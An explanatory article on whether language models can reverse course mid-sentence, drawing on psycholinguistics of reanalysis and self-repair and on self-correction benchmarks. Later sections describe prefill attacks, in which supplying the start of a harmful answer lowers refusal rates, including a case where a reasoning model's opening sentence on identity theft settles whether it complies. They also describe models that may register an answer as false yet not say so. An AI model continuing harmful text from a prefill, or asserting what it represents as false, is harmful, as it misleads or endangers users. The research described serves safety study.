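# Can language models reverse course midway through a sentence?

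## What it means for a model to reverse course mid-sentence

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model picks each one based on all the text so far, which researchers call the prefix. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. They normally can't take a token back, so a bad start to a sentence is a problem. People often break off a sentence that started wrong and repair it. Can a language model do the same, or does it have to finish the sentence first?

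Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with no full stop yet. The right answer is Canberra.

### How the model picks the next token

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 100,000 of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets the procedure out as a single sampling rule. In simplified notation, with zᵢ for the score of token i:

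p(next token = i | prefix) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The scores depend on the whole prefix, up to a limit of around 100,000 tokens. Whoever runs the model can set the temperature, τ, and a low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens. The program draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and starts again.

Krishnamurthy works through one step with three candidate words that score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Give those scores to Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne as candidates to follow "The capital of Australia is". At τ = 1 the probabilities come out at 66%, 24% and 10%. At τ = 0.5 Canberra rises to 86% and Sydney drops to 12%. So at the higher setting a model that ranks the right answer first will still write "Sydney" about one time in four, by the luck of the draw. (A real model would presumably give more lopsided scores for so well-known a capital,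 but the mechanism is the same.)

Once the model has sampled "Sydney", the word becomes part of the prefix. The next computation uses the user's question, the model's opening words and the mistaken city together. Krishnamurthy remarks that even the user's prompt has no special status once generation starts. Chat systems do insert markers that show who is speaking in each turn, and a model can learn to treat the turns differently, but no marker distinguishes a correct word from a mistaken one.

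While processing a token, the model also computes internal states for it, which are long lists of numbers at each layer of the network. When the model processes later tokens, it reads these states through attention, which mixes information from earlier positions and gives more weight to the most relevant ones. The states at "Sydney" depend only on "Sydney" and what came before it, so nothing the model writes afterwards can alter them, and the software can cache them instead of recomputing them. If the model goes on to write "no, Canberra", the states at "Sydney" remain unchanged and the model can still read them when processing later tokens. The same is true of the states at "is", which the model computed before it drew "Sydney" and which may carry some trace of its preference for Canberra.

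None of this strictly traps the model. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, including the comma and the "no" that would begin a correction. There is one exception: some systems discard all but the highest-scoring tokens before drawing, and a rare exit then becomes impossible. But a correction usually takes several tokens in a row, and their probabilities multiply:

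p(", no, Canberra" | … Sydney) = p("," | … Sydney) × p("no" | … Sydney,) × …

A single improbable step makes the whole sequence improbable. Krishnamurthy argues that the usual architecture neither amplifies a small factual deviation much nor pulls the text back towards the truth, so generation drifts on without "a strong restoring force". This account is informal. How often a model turns back depends on the probabilities it has learned, not on the sampling rule alone.

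### Four kinds of reversal

A model that has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could still change its answer to Canberra in several ways, which differ in when the change happens and what the reader sees.

| Kind | How the example might continue | Where the change comes |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | "The capital of Australia is Sydney's smaller rival, Canberra." | Inside the sentence, which stays grammatical |
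| Break-off | "The capital of Australia is Sydney, no, Canberra." | Inside the sentence, which it interrupts |
| Next-sentence correction | "The capital of Australia is Sydney. That is wrong: it is Canberra." | After the faulty sentence has ended |
| Deletion | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | In text already written, where "Canberra" replaces "Sydney" |

Strictly speaking, only the swerve and the break-off are mid-sentence reversals. In a next-sentence correction, the model finishes the false statement before retracting it. Deletion requires a different kind of system, such as the one in *Reviser* (2026), which can remove text it has already produced.

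Unlike the other kinds of reversal, a swerve may escape the reader's notice. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney's", the possessive ending turns "Sydney" from the answer into part of a description of the answer, and the finished sentence contains no false claim. Whether the model can swerve depends heavily on the words it has already written. Had it written "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which", it would have had no easy grammatical way to swerve, and breaking off would be the obvious remaining way to change course before the full stop.

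Published terms don't match these distinctions exactly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses "mid-generation self-correction" for a model that fixes an error while continuing from a corrupted prefix, without a new prompt or a second attempt. The procedure cuts the text after a completed step of reasoning, so the repair follows the faulty step and is normally a next-sentence correction rather than a mid-sentence reversal. The paper also distinguishes self-correction from "silent bypass", in which the model reaches the right answer without ever mentioning the error.

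*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies what it calls retraction, a model's immediate and unprompted acknowledgement that the answer it has just given is wrong. The model doesn't have to correct the answer, so "Sydney, no, that's wrong" is a retraction even if the model never says "Canberra". The swerve in the table is not a retraction, because the model gives Canberra without acknowledging that it had started on a wrong answer.

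Engineers sometimes have to choose between these styles. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model starts the answer and a larger one continues it, so the larger model may have to continue from a faulty opening. By default, the larger model corrects the error in a separate sentence labelled "Correction:". In another mode, it moves away from the error with a separate bridging sentence of at most twelve words.

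### Why a model might carry on

Suppose the model continues without correcting itself: "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a harbour city of five million people." It could do this for at least three reasons, which require different remedies.

A model may fail to reverse course because it lacks the knowledge. If it didn't learn in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it has no grounds for turning back after naming another city. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate wrong answers of this type from those a model gives even though it holds the right answer in its parameters, the numbers set by training. The distinction matters for any test of reversal, because a model that continues confidently from a falsehood it can't recognise has shown ignorance, and its ability to change course remains untested.

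A model may also have the knowledge and not apply it. A model that has called Sydney the capital of Australia may answer correctly when asked about it in a fresh conversation. Yang and Jia distinguish what a model knows, as separate questions reveal it, from its "momentary belief", the judgement of an answer's correctness that its internal states carry while it is writing. The two can differ. "Belief" is their technical term, and the distinction doesn't require the model to have convictions. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers a related diagnosis, calling the failure to correct one's own errors "an activation problem rather than a knowledge problem".

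The remaining possibility is that the model detects the problem, but the words it has already written make it hard to change course. After "Sydney, a harbour city of five million", the most likely next tokens complete the phrase. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this kind of pressure towards grammatical and semantic coherence. The summary reports that the pressure can lead a model to finish a sentence even after it has detected that it should refuse.

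All three reasons apply to harmful text as well as false text. A model may fail to detect that a request is dangerous, detect such requests in general but miss a particular one, or detect the danger a few words too late.

The three cases can look identical because the output is the same wrong sentence. Asking the model a separate question about Canberra can distinguish missing knowledge from the other two. Telling those two apart is harder because it requires finding out what the model registered while writing, which the text alone may not show. Yang and Jia also consider the possibility that a model represents its answer as false and still does not say so, which could happen even where the grammar would easily allow a correction. Why a model made a mistake is also a separate question from why it stuck to it. In the worked example above, "Sydney" was a chance draw, but chance does not explain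 why the model went on to mention the harbour.

### The tools of study

To test whether a model will reverse course, researchers need a sentence that has already gone wrong. Waiting for the model to produce one is slow, so they often write it themselves and supply it as a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer that the model then continues as its own. This gives them exact control over the error, but it may be a mistake the model would never have made. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, part of its guide for developers, states that Claude models from version 4.6 on do not accept a prefilled final turn. Anyone running a model with downloadable weights can still supply any prefix.

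Researchers use other tools to examine a model's internal states. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from those states, such as whether the answer just written is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

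A feature is a direction in those internal states that corresponds to a roughly identifiable concept, such as a city or a rhyme. In activation steering, the experimenter adds a direction to the model's internal states to bias what the model writes next (*SLAM*, 2026). One common method is to subtract the average state after incorrect answers from the average state after correct ones, then add or subtract a multiple of the difference while the model is writing. If the text then changes as expected, that is causal evidence that a probe alone cannot supply.

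### Hidden working and the visible answer

Developers train reasoning models to write out extended working before they answer. The model draws the tokens in this working by the same rule, and the working can be full of false starts. Yang and Jia exclude reasoning models from their study, noting that these models often retract, with phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not right", but also explore alternatives redundantly.

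The user may see none of this. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens but offers summaries of them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, says the same of Claude's raw reasoning, and adds that developers cannot turn thinking off on several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. A reasoning model might therefore write "Sydney" in its reasoning, reject it there, and then produce "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with no visible trace of the reversal.

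Anthropic says that a model answering in a single pass gets no scratch work, no checking and no change of approach halfway through, and it presents thinking as the remedy. The claim is a sensible rule of thumb for developers, but taken literally it is too strong, because the sampling rule allows a model to break off at any point. Models with hidden working also still make visible corrections. *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, published by Anthropic, reports that this 2026 model narrates corrections to its earlier statements more than its predecessors did, and offers developers an instruction to limit the habit.

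A model that readily writes "wait" in a scratchpad may behave differently in the middle of a sentence addressed to a user, so evidence about hidden reasoning cannot be treated as evidence about answers.

### Why it matters, and where researchers part ways

When a model gets a fact wrong, an early reversal helps because many readers take in an answer as it appears on the screen, and few question it afterwards. Yang and Jia point out that a model that retracts without prompting spares the user that work and lowers the risk of spreading misinformation. In the Canberra example, a late correction still helps if the reader gets that far.

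Timing can matter more when an answer is harmful, because a correction doesn't remove information the user has already seen. If a model starts to give dangerous instructions and can stop only at the end of a sentence, the user keeps whatever the first sentence contained. A model that could stop after three words would reveal much less.

There are three main views of what keeps language models from reversing course mid-sentence. The first is that once a model begins a sentence, it continues to the end because the pull towards grammar and coherence outweighs whatever would make it stop. The second is that models can already reverse course but rarely do because they lack a trigger. The third is that models can only add to what they have written and need a way to delete it.

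## How people change course within a sentence

People change course mid-sentence both as readers and as speakers. A reader who has misunderstood the start of a sentence has to reinterpret words they have already read, which psychologists call reanalysis. A speaker who has said the wrong word can stop and replace it, which they call self-repair. Words such as "but" and "even so" signal that the opposite of what the text seemed to be leading up to will follow. Theories of all three are older than language models, and each describes something similar to part of what a model would have to do to get from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

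### When the reader has gone wrong

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a grammatical sentence that most people stumble over. "While" opens a subordinate clause, so a main clause has to follow. "Hunted" can stand alone or take an object, and "the deer" looks like an object, so the reader assumes the man hunted the deer. But the next word, "ran", needs a subject, and the reader has already taken the only candidate, "the deer", as the object of "hunted".

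To recover, the reader has to detach "the deer" from "hunted" and make it the subject of "ran". They also have to reinterpret "hunted" as having no object, so that the man is hunting something the sentence doesn't name. A comma after "hunted" would have prevented the misreading.

Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because it misleads the reader. Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, attributed the initial mistake to a habit they called late closure, in which readers attach each new word to the clause or phrase they are already processing, where the grammar allows it. Another habit, minimal attachment, is to prefer the analysis with the fewest nodes in the sentence's tree diagram. On this account people are serial parsers, who build one analysis and keep it until it fails. Frazier and Rayner contrasted this with two alternatives,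 in which readers build every permissible analysis at once or postpone the decision until later words settle it.

To choose between these accounts, they tracked the eyes of 16 students reading sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him". Each sentence also had an easier version. Here, the easier version adds "this" before "seems", which makes "a mile" the object of "jogs". Readers who build all analyses at once should slow down in the ambiguous stretch of both versions. Readers who postpone the decision should slow down where the ambiguity ends in both versions. Only serial readers, who pursue one analysis from the start, should find one version harder than the other.

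Students read the garden-path sentences more slowly, spending 62.5 milliseconds per letter compared with 52.5 on the others. On their first pass through the ambiguous phrase, they read all versions at about the same speed. The difficulty began at the words that ruled out reading the phrase as an object. When the ambiguous phrase was long ("a mile and a half"), the average fixation rose from 236 milliseconds just before those words to 301 when readers first reached them, so readers registered the problem, at some level, as soon as they looked at those words. When the phrase was short, the rise was smaller and not statistically reliable.

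The experiment does not rule out parallel parsing because, as Frazier and Rayner acknowledged, it tested only the simplest version. A reader could consider several analyses at once but favour one, and would then also have trouble when that one failed. Constraint-based theories work roughly like this. According to the summary in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001), these theories hold that readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunt" because the verb may take an object more often than not and because the comma is missing. Virtually every theory predicts that readers will have trouble at "ran".

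Frazier and Rayner also studied how readers recover. A reader could start the sentence again, or back up one decision at a time until the mistaken one turned up. The eye movements fitted neither pattern. Readers typically used whatever clue they had about the type of error to go to the part that needed changing, which Frazier and Rayner called selective reanalysis. They used the same idea to explain why some sentences defeat almost everyone. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the words before "fell" already make a complete sentence. "Fell" needs a subject and there is no spare noun phrase nearby to provide one. Nothing points the reader back to the real mistake, which was to take "raced" as the main verb. (The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.)

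Recovery gets harder the longer a reader has held the wrong analysis. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) found that adding words to the ambiguous phrase did not in itself make recovery harder. Readers easily reanalysed "the brown and furry deer" but struggled with "the deer that was brown and furry". In the harder version the noun comes early, so the reader takes the deer as the object of "hunted" and then reads several more words before reaching "ran".

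### The wrong reading often survives

Most researchers had assumed that reanalysis either succeeds or fails. Christianson and colleagues tested this by asking people what they had understood. After "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", the researchers asked, "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The sentence doesn't say that he did, so the correct answer was "no".

A "yes" may be an ordinary guess, since a man who is hunting while a deer is running is quite likely hunting the deer. To control for this, each garden-path sentence had a comparison sentence with similar content and no garden path. The table gives one example of each type, with the average over all sentences of that type. In these experiments, people read the whole sentence at their own pace.

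| Garden-path sentence | Wrong "yes" | How the comparison sentence differed | Wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods | 28.6% | "hunted" had its own object, "the pheasant" | 10.7% |
| The same, with "the deer that was brown and graceful" | 43.7% | "hunted" had its own object, "the pheasant" | 16.3% |
| As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor | 73.3% | the main clause came first | 50.8% |
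| While Anna dressed the baby … spit up on the bed | 57.3% | a comma followed "dressed" | 11.5% |

The steak sentences support the objection, since half the answers were "yes" even when the main clause came first and nothing could mislead the reader. The sentences about Anna are better evidence. "Anna dressed", with no object, can only mean that she dressed herself, so a reader who has fully reanalysed the sentence has no reason to infer that she dressed the baby. People still said "yes" more than half the time after the garden-path sentence, but seldom when a comma prevented the misreading. In a separate experiment that put the main clause first instead of adding a comma, they said "yes" 65.6% of the time after the garden-path sentence and 12.5% after the reordered one.

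After the hunting sentences in the table, people were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they were not guessing. Their confidence in wrong answers averaged about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. People gave fewer wrong answers when the wrong reading made less sense. When the deer "paced in the zoo", wrong answers after the short version fell to 11.1%, about the level of the comparison sentences.

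People did partly recover. After a garden path, they correctly answered whether the steak fell to the floor about 88% of the time. They had made the steak the subject of "fell" but had also kept it as the object of the verb in the clause about Harry. Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often settle for a "good enough" interpretation, fixing the problem that stopped them and leaving the rest of the misreading in place. In a test with questions only about the main clause, these readers would have appeared to recover fully.

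Researchers still disagree about what exactly remains of a first reading after people revise it. Christianson and colleagues thought that people don't finish repairing the grammatical structure. They argued that if a correct analysis competed with the old one, the newer one should tend to win and people should feel less sure. *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) uses two eye-tracking experiments to argue that the two analyses do compete, because readers build the correct structure but fail to clear away the first one. On either account, an abandoned reading can persist after it is corrected, and it can even affect the sentences people later produce. Ding (2026) looks for this effect on later sentences in language models in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*.

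### When the speaker has gone wrong

A reader who misinterprets a garden-path sentence has misread correct wording. When a speaker says "left" instead of "pink", the word itself is wrong, and the listener has already heard it.

The classic account is Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*. Fifty-three Dutch speakers described patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them, and in 2,809 descriptions they repaired themselves 959 times. One repair, in translation, ran: "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue." Levelt divides such an utterance into three parts:

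- The original utterance, "Go from left again to", contains the faulty stretch, "left". The speaker got three syllables past it before stopping.
- The editing phase follows the interruption. It often contains an editing term, here "uh".
- The repair, "from pink again to blue", goes back one word before the error, to "from", and puts "pink" where "left" had been.

About 42% of the repairs corrected errors. Another 30% replaced something true but badly put, such as "a blue spot" where "a blue disc" was more exact. In 25%, the speaker hesitated or repeated a word and then carried on without changing anything, as in "Then right, uh, grey".

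Levelt proposed a theory, known as the perceptual loop, of how speakers notice that something is wrong. He thought that they cannot observe the processes that choose their words and can only check the results, first in "inner speech", the planned words just before the mouth produces them, and again when they hear themselves speak. Both times, he proposed, they use the system with which they understand other people, working out what the words mean and comparing that with what they intended to say.

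The repairs that changed nothing offer some support for an inner check, since a speaker who hesitates before a word may have caught a problem before saying it. Levelt granted that nobody can tell what the problem was in these cases, or whether there was one. He also noted that many repairs come late. A monitor built into word selection should catch a wrong word at once, but speakers often continued for several syllables before stopping. He did not call any of this evidence decisive.

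Whatever its mechanism, the monitor misses many errors. Levelt checked every description for wrong colour names and found 472. Speakers had corrected 218 of them, or 46%. They corrected 57% of the errors at the end of a phrase but only about 15% of those in some earlier positions. Levelt inferred that speakers attend to their own words most closely as a phrase ends.

### When speakers stop

Levelt's Main Interruption Rule reads, "Stop the flow of speech immediately upon detecting the occasion of repair." By "immediately" he meant within about a fifth of a second. If the rule holds, speakers should stop without waiting for a convenient boundary.

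Speakers often interrupt themselves before finishing a word or phrase. In the 777 interruptions that Levelt classified by position, they stopped inside a word 172 times, or 22%. In 67 of those cases, the fragment was not a possible Dutch word. When speakers stopped between words, they were in the middle of a phrase 26% of the time if they stopped right after the faulty part, and 34% of the time if they had continued past it.

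Speakers still stopped at phrase boundaries more often than chance would predict. Among those who had continued past the error, 66% of stops fell at a boundary, compared with 58% at matched points in utterances without repairs. Speakers who stopped at once did so at a boundary at least as often (74%). This is evidence against the explanation that speakers notice the error and then finish the phrase, which would make immediate stops less likely to fall at boundaries. Levelt concluded that the phrase influences when speakers notice trouble, and that they stop as soon as they notice.

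Levelt had to allow one exception. Among speakers who stopped at the trouble spot, 32% of those correcting an error broke off inside the word, compared with 11% of those improving inexact wording. Speakers who had already moved on to a correct word usually finished it. He thought this was because cutting a word short signals to the listener that the word is wrong.

Levelt's rule treats a late stop as a sign of late detection, but a speaker might notice the problem early and keep talking while preparing the repair. *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* (2008) describes a choice between stopping at once, for accuracy, and stopping only when the repair is ready, for fluency. The study measured the gap between stopping and resuming in 448 repairs, from corrections of a single sound to complete fresh starts, and concluded that speakers stop when they are ready to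 produce the repair. If so, the extra syllables in Levelt's recordings overstate how long speakers took to notice their errors.

It is also in doubt whether people compare a planned word's meaning with what they intend to say. In *Halting in Single Word Production*, people named pictures and had to halt when they received a signal. Halting was harder when the signal sounded like the picture's name, but similarity of meaning made no difference. This suggests that people check the sound of a planned word more than its meaning, at least when producing single words. Other theories do without the loop and propose that error detection happens during word selection, triggered when two candidate words compete for the same slot.

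### How a repair fits the sentence

Levelt's speakers used an editing term after stopping in 58% of cases. "Uh" was the most common, though they used it less the further they had gone past an error. They used "no" and "sorry" mostly for errors. The Dutch "dus" ("thus") introduced refinements and never followed an error, which fits its meaning, since "thus" builds on what came before. "No" rejects what came before, so it is a correction marker, a word that signals a reversal. "Uh" shows only that something has delayed the speaker.

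A repair has to fit what came before it. Almost all speakers restart at the beginning of a phrase, as an older idea held, but this reveals little about repair because most words in Dutch, as in English, begin some phrase. Of the stretches Levelt picked for comparison, 89% also began at a phrase boundary. The older idea also allows bad repairs such as "Did you go right, you go left?"

He proposed a stricter test that uses "and". Call the interrupted utterance α and the repair γ. The repair is well formed if and only if some string β completes the phrase the speaker was in, so that

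α β and γ

is itself a grammatical sentence. "To the right is a green, a blue node" passes, because with β = "node" it becomes "To the right is a green node and a blue node". "Did you go right, you go left?" fails, because "Did you go right and you go left?" is not English. The test concerns grammar and ignores truth. "The capital of Australia is Sydney, no, Canberra" passes, since "The capital of Australia is Sydney and Canberra" is false but grammatical.

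Levelt excluded utterances that were already ungrammatical and applied the test to 913 repairs. Seventeen looked problematic. In eight of these, the repair and the "and" sentence were equally odd, as the rule predicts. The other nine were real difficulties for the rule.

Levelt's rule may cover only some repairs. Van Wijk and Kempen (1987), in *A dual system for producing self-repairs in spontaneous speech*, elicited corrections experimentally and found that the rule applied only when speakers reformulated what they were saying. When speakers merely exchanged one word for another, a different set of rules applied. "Sydney, no, Canberra" looks like a simple exchange, so although it fits Levelt's rule, the rule may not explain its form.

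### "But" and "even so"

Unlike "no", "but" usually doesn't take back what came before it. In *If's, And's and But's about Conjunction* (1971), Robin Lakoff described the common case as denial of expectation, in which the speaker asserts two things even though the first would normally suggest that the second is false. In "Sydney is Australia's largest city, but it is not the capital", the first half might lead a listener to suppose that Sydney is the capital. The second half blocks that inference, and the first half remains true.

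The clauses joined by "but" can also conflict less directly. "The hotel is beautiful, but it is expensive" sounds natural, even though a hotel's beauty doesn't suggest that it is cheap. Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot, in *Deux mais en français?* (1977), explained such sentences by the conclusions that the clauses support. The hotel's beauty is a reason to book it despite the expense, which is a reason not to, and the speaker gives more weight to what follows "but".

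They also separated this "but" from a corrective one, as in "The capital is not Sydney but Canberra". English uses the same word for both, while German uses "aber" for the first and "sondern" for the correction, as in "Die Hauptstadt ist nicht Sydney, sondern Canberra." Spanish similarly distinguishes "pero" from "sino". The corrective word must follow a negation and introduces a replacement for what was negated, whereas a speaker who uses "aber" still accepts the first half of the sentence.

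Theories of discourse treat the "aber" pattern as concession. In *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (1988), William Mann and Sandra Thompson divided texts into central and supporting parts. In a concession, the writer accepts the supporting part and admits that it seems to conflict with the central one, but treats the two as compatible. In one of their examples, the writer concedes that dioxin is toxic to certain animals, then plays down the danger to people. The writer admits the awkward fact first to make the reader more willing to accept the main point. So writers often plan a concession from the start, rather than using it to correct an error.

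Experiments show that readers act on these words quickly. In *Reversing expectations during discourse comprehension* (2015), Ming Xiang and Gina Kuperberg measured the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is smaller when the word fits what the reader expects. Participants read short stories in which Elizabeth either aced or failed a history exam, then went home and celebrated. In some versions, "Even so" introduced the last sentence. Without it, "celebrated" fits a student who aced the exam; with it, the verb fits one who failed. The N400 was smaller when the verb fit in this way, so readers had reversed their prediction before reaching it. Context also helped readers more with words that fit the story when "even so" was present than when it was absent.

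The reversal seems to take effort. In *The online processing of causal and concessive discourse connectives* (2021), Judith Köhne-Fuetterer and colleagues compared words meaning "therefore" with words meaning "nevertheless", in German and English. In German, an adjective's ending can reveal the gender of the coming noun, and even before the noun appeared, readers responded to an ending that didn't match the one they expected. The words meaning "nevertheless" themselves also produced a larger late brain response than those meaning "therefore", which the researchers interpreted as the effort of reversing an expectation. The participants were reading changes of direction that someone else had written, so the experiments don't show that a connective helps a writer change course.

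### Where the comparison with a model holds

Reanalysis corresponds to what a model does when it reads text it is given. Like a person, a model that reads "ran" has to connect it with "the deer". A person can look back at "hunted" and process it again, but a model can't look back in that way. As Ding notes, the model's states for "the deer" were computed before "ran" and don't change, so any correction has to happen in the states of later words.

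The comparison also covers the model's own text, because a model reads what it has written in order to continue. In a swerve, the writer escapes an error by making the reader reanalyse earlier words. The possessive ending in "Sydney's smaller rival, Canberra" changes how the reader interprets "Sydney", just as "ran" changes how the reader interprets "the deer". If the results of Christianson and colleagues carry over, some readers of a swerve might still think of Sydney as the capital afterwards, although none of these experiments tested such a sentence.

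A break-off more closely resembles self-repair. Every model has a counterpart to Levelt's outer check, since it must process "Sydney" before it can choose the next token. In Levelt's theory, speakers also use one system to understand themselves and others, and a language model likewise uses a single network to process the user's words and its own. A model can even stop inside a word, because a token may be only part of a word.

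The inner check is harder to match to anything in a language model. A reasoning model can catch an error in its hidden reasoning, but a model that answers directly has no such draft. In Levelt's theory, speakers also compare their words with an intended message. Rereading "Sydney" helps a model only if something in its internal states serves as that message, and rereading alone doesn't show that anything does. A theory in which competition between candidate words signals an error requires less of a model, because its scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney" already record such competition. However, the prefix keeps only the winning token, not those scores.

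Connectives follow the same grammar for a model as for a person. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model can't use the corrective "but", because the sentence contains no "not". The other "but" would not retract the false claim. A model could still write "The capital of Australia is Sydney in many people's minds, but in fact it is Canberra", where "in many people's minds" withdraws the claim before "but" appears.

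## How mid-generation reversal is measured

Levelt's recordings showed where each speaker stopped, sometimes to the syllable. Language model researchers seldom record anything so precise. Most check either whether the model admitted its mistake or whether it eventually reached the right answer, and a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### Retraction recall and precision

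Yang and Jia ask a model something like "Name a politician who was born in New York City", sample an answer, put it at the start of the model's turn and let the model continue. They keep only wrong answers that the model contradicts when asked separate questions, such as where the politician was born, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a failure to retract. Another model then judges whether the continuation retracts the answer.

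recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers

precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, then retracts 25 of the wrong ones and 3 of the right ones. Its recall is 25/100, or 0.25, and its precision is 25/28, or about 0.89. Neither number is enough alone, since a model that retracted everything would have perfect recall, and one that retracted only a single wrong answer would have perfect precision.

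Precision also depends on what share of the model's answers are right. If the same model gave 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and retracted them at the same rates, it would retract 27 right answers and 25 wrong ones, for a precision of only 0.48. High precision on a test where the model makes many mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a retraction in ordinary use.

Recall counts all failures to retract equally. A model that ends its turn right after the name, as Llama 3.1 8B did about 74% of the time on one of the two question sets, scores the same as a model that goes on to defend its answer. A swerve also counts as a failure because it isn't a retraction.

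### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* places the same error in the user's turn or the model's turn and compares how often the model still reaches the right answer in each case.

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with it in the user's turn)

A model with an accuracy of 0.30 on errors in its own output and 0.85 on errors in the user's message has a blind spot of 1 − 0.30/0.85, or about 0.65. A model with accuracies of 0.06 and 0.17 gets the same result, although it corrects few errors of either kind. If a model never corrects the user's errors, the benchmark sets its blind spot to zero, so a model that can't correct anything gets a perfect score.

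Since only the final answer counts, a model that silently ignores the error scores as well as one that corrects it. The comparison also changes more than whose turn contains the error. The model starts a new turn after an error in the user's turn but continues the same turn after an error in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* acknowledges that its design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the turn's position.

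### Restarts that improve the answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models off topic with activation steering while they answered everyday "explain how" questions. They then counted the responses in which the model explicitly started again, with words such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" Their main measure is a product:

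successful restart rate = share of responses with a restart × share of those restarts that improve the answer

If 20 of 200 responses contain a restart and 12 of the 20 improve, the rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. Reporting the two factors separately helps because a model might learn to restart more often without getting better at it. A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 100, and a restart counts as an improvement if the last attempt scores higher than the first. A rise from 5 to 10 therefore counts as much as a rise from 0 to 75.

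### Continuing from successive points

Safety researchers often vary how much of a harmful answer is already in place when the model takes over.

refusal rate at length d = refusals / harmful requests tested with a prefill of length d

Suppose a model's refusal rate on harmful requests is 95% with no prefill, 60% after ten tokens of a harmful answer and 20% after a hundred. Prefill lengths aren't always comparable between studies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which proposes a defence against such prefills, counts tokens of the answer and treats 100 to 200 of them as a shallow prefill. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trains models on prefills of up to 500 words, placed in the reasoning instead of the answer. Neither unit shows whether the prefill stops in the middle of a sentence or at the end of one.

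In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a model's own wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems. They cut each solution at ten equally spaced tokens and let the model continue 16 times from each cut.

success at a cut = continuations that reach the right answer / 16

If 12 of 16 continuations succeed from the second cut and 2 of 16 from the sixth, the success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.125. Somewhere between those cuts, the solution passed a point from which the model seldom recovers. But the second cut may come before the mistake, and then the high success rate shows only that the model could have avoided the mistake. The estimates are also rough, since with 16 attempts a true success rate of 0.5 can easily be measured as 0.3 or 0.7.

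In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) resampled a reasoning model's response to a harmful request ten times from the request alone, ten times with the first sentence of its reasoning in place, ten times with the first two, and so on. An evaluator scored only the final answers, from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If half the answers fully comply and the rest refuse when the model has only the request, but all ten fully comply once the first sentence is added, the standard deviation of the scores drops from 0.5 to 0, which means the first sentence has settled the outcome.

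In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, the outcome was often settled that early. When its reasoning opened with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might commit identity theft with stolen credit cards, the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.98. When it opened by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do this, the score was 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning, so these results don't show how common the pattern is. They also cut the reasoning only between sentences, so the method can identify which sentence mattered but not which word.

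### Injected errors and own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* relies on injected errors because experimenters who write the error themselves can place it in several contexts. If a model corrects an error in the user's turn but not the same error in its own, it evidently has the knowledge to correct it but hasn't used it.

The blind-spot formula is uninformative for a model's own errors. The researchers collect mistakes that the model left uncorrected, so accuracy in the model's turn is zero by definition. The blind spot is therefore 1 for any model that catches even one of them in the user's turn. *Self-Correction Bench* instead reports the share of these errors that the model catches when the user presents them, which is 4.3% to 10.8%. The model may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

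*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which also injects errors, concedes that no model would spontaneously write its inserted sentences, one of which gives the answer as "clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". Models corrected such errors in 27% of continuations, but a sentence that looks out of place may be easier to reject than a plausible slip. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) stays closer to the model's own writing. The tested model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model makes a small change, such as turning "1.5" into "15", and the tested model continues from the altered text. The mistake still isn't the tested model's own, even though it wrote most of the text.

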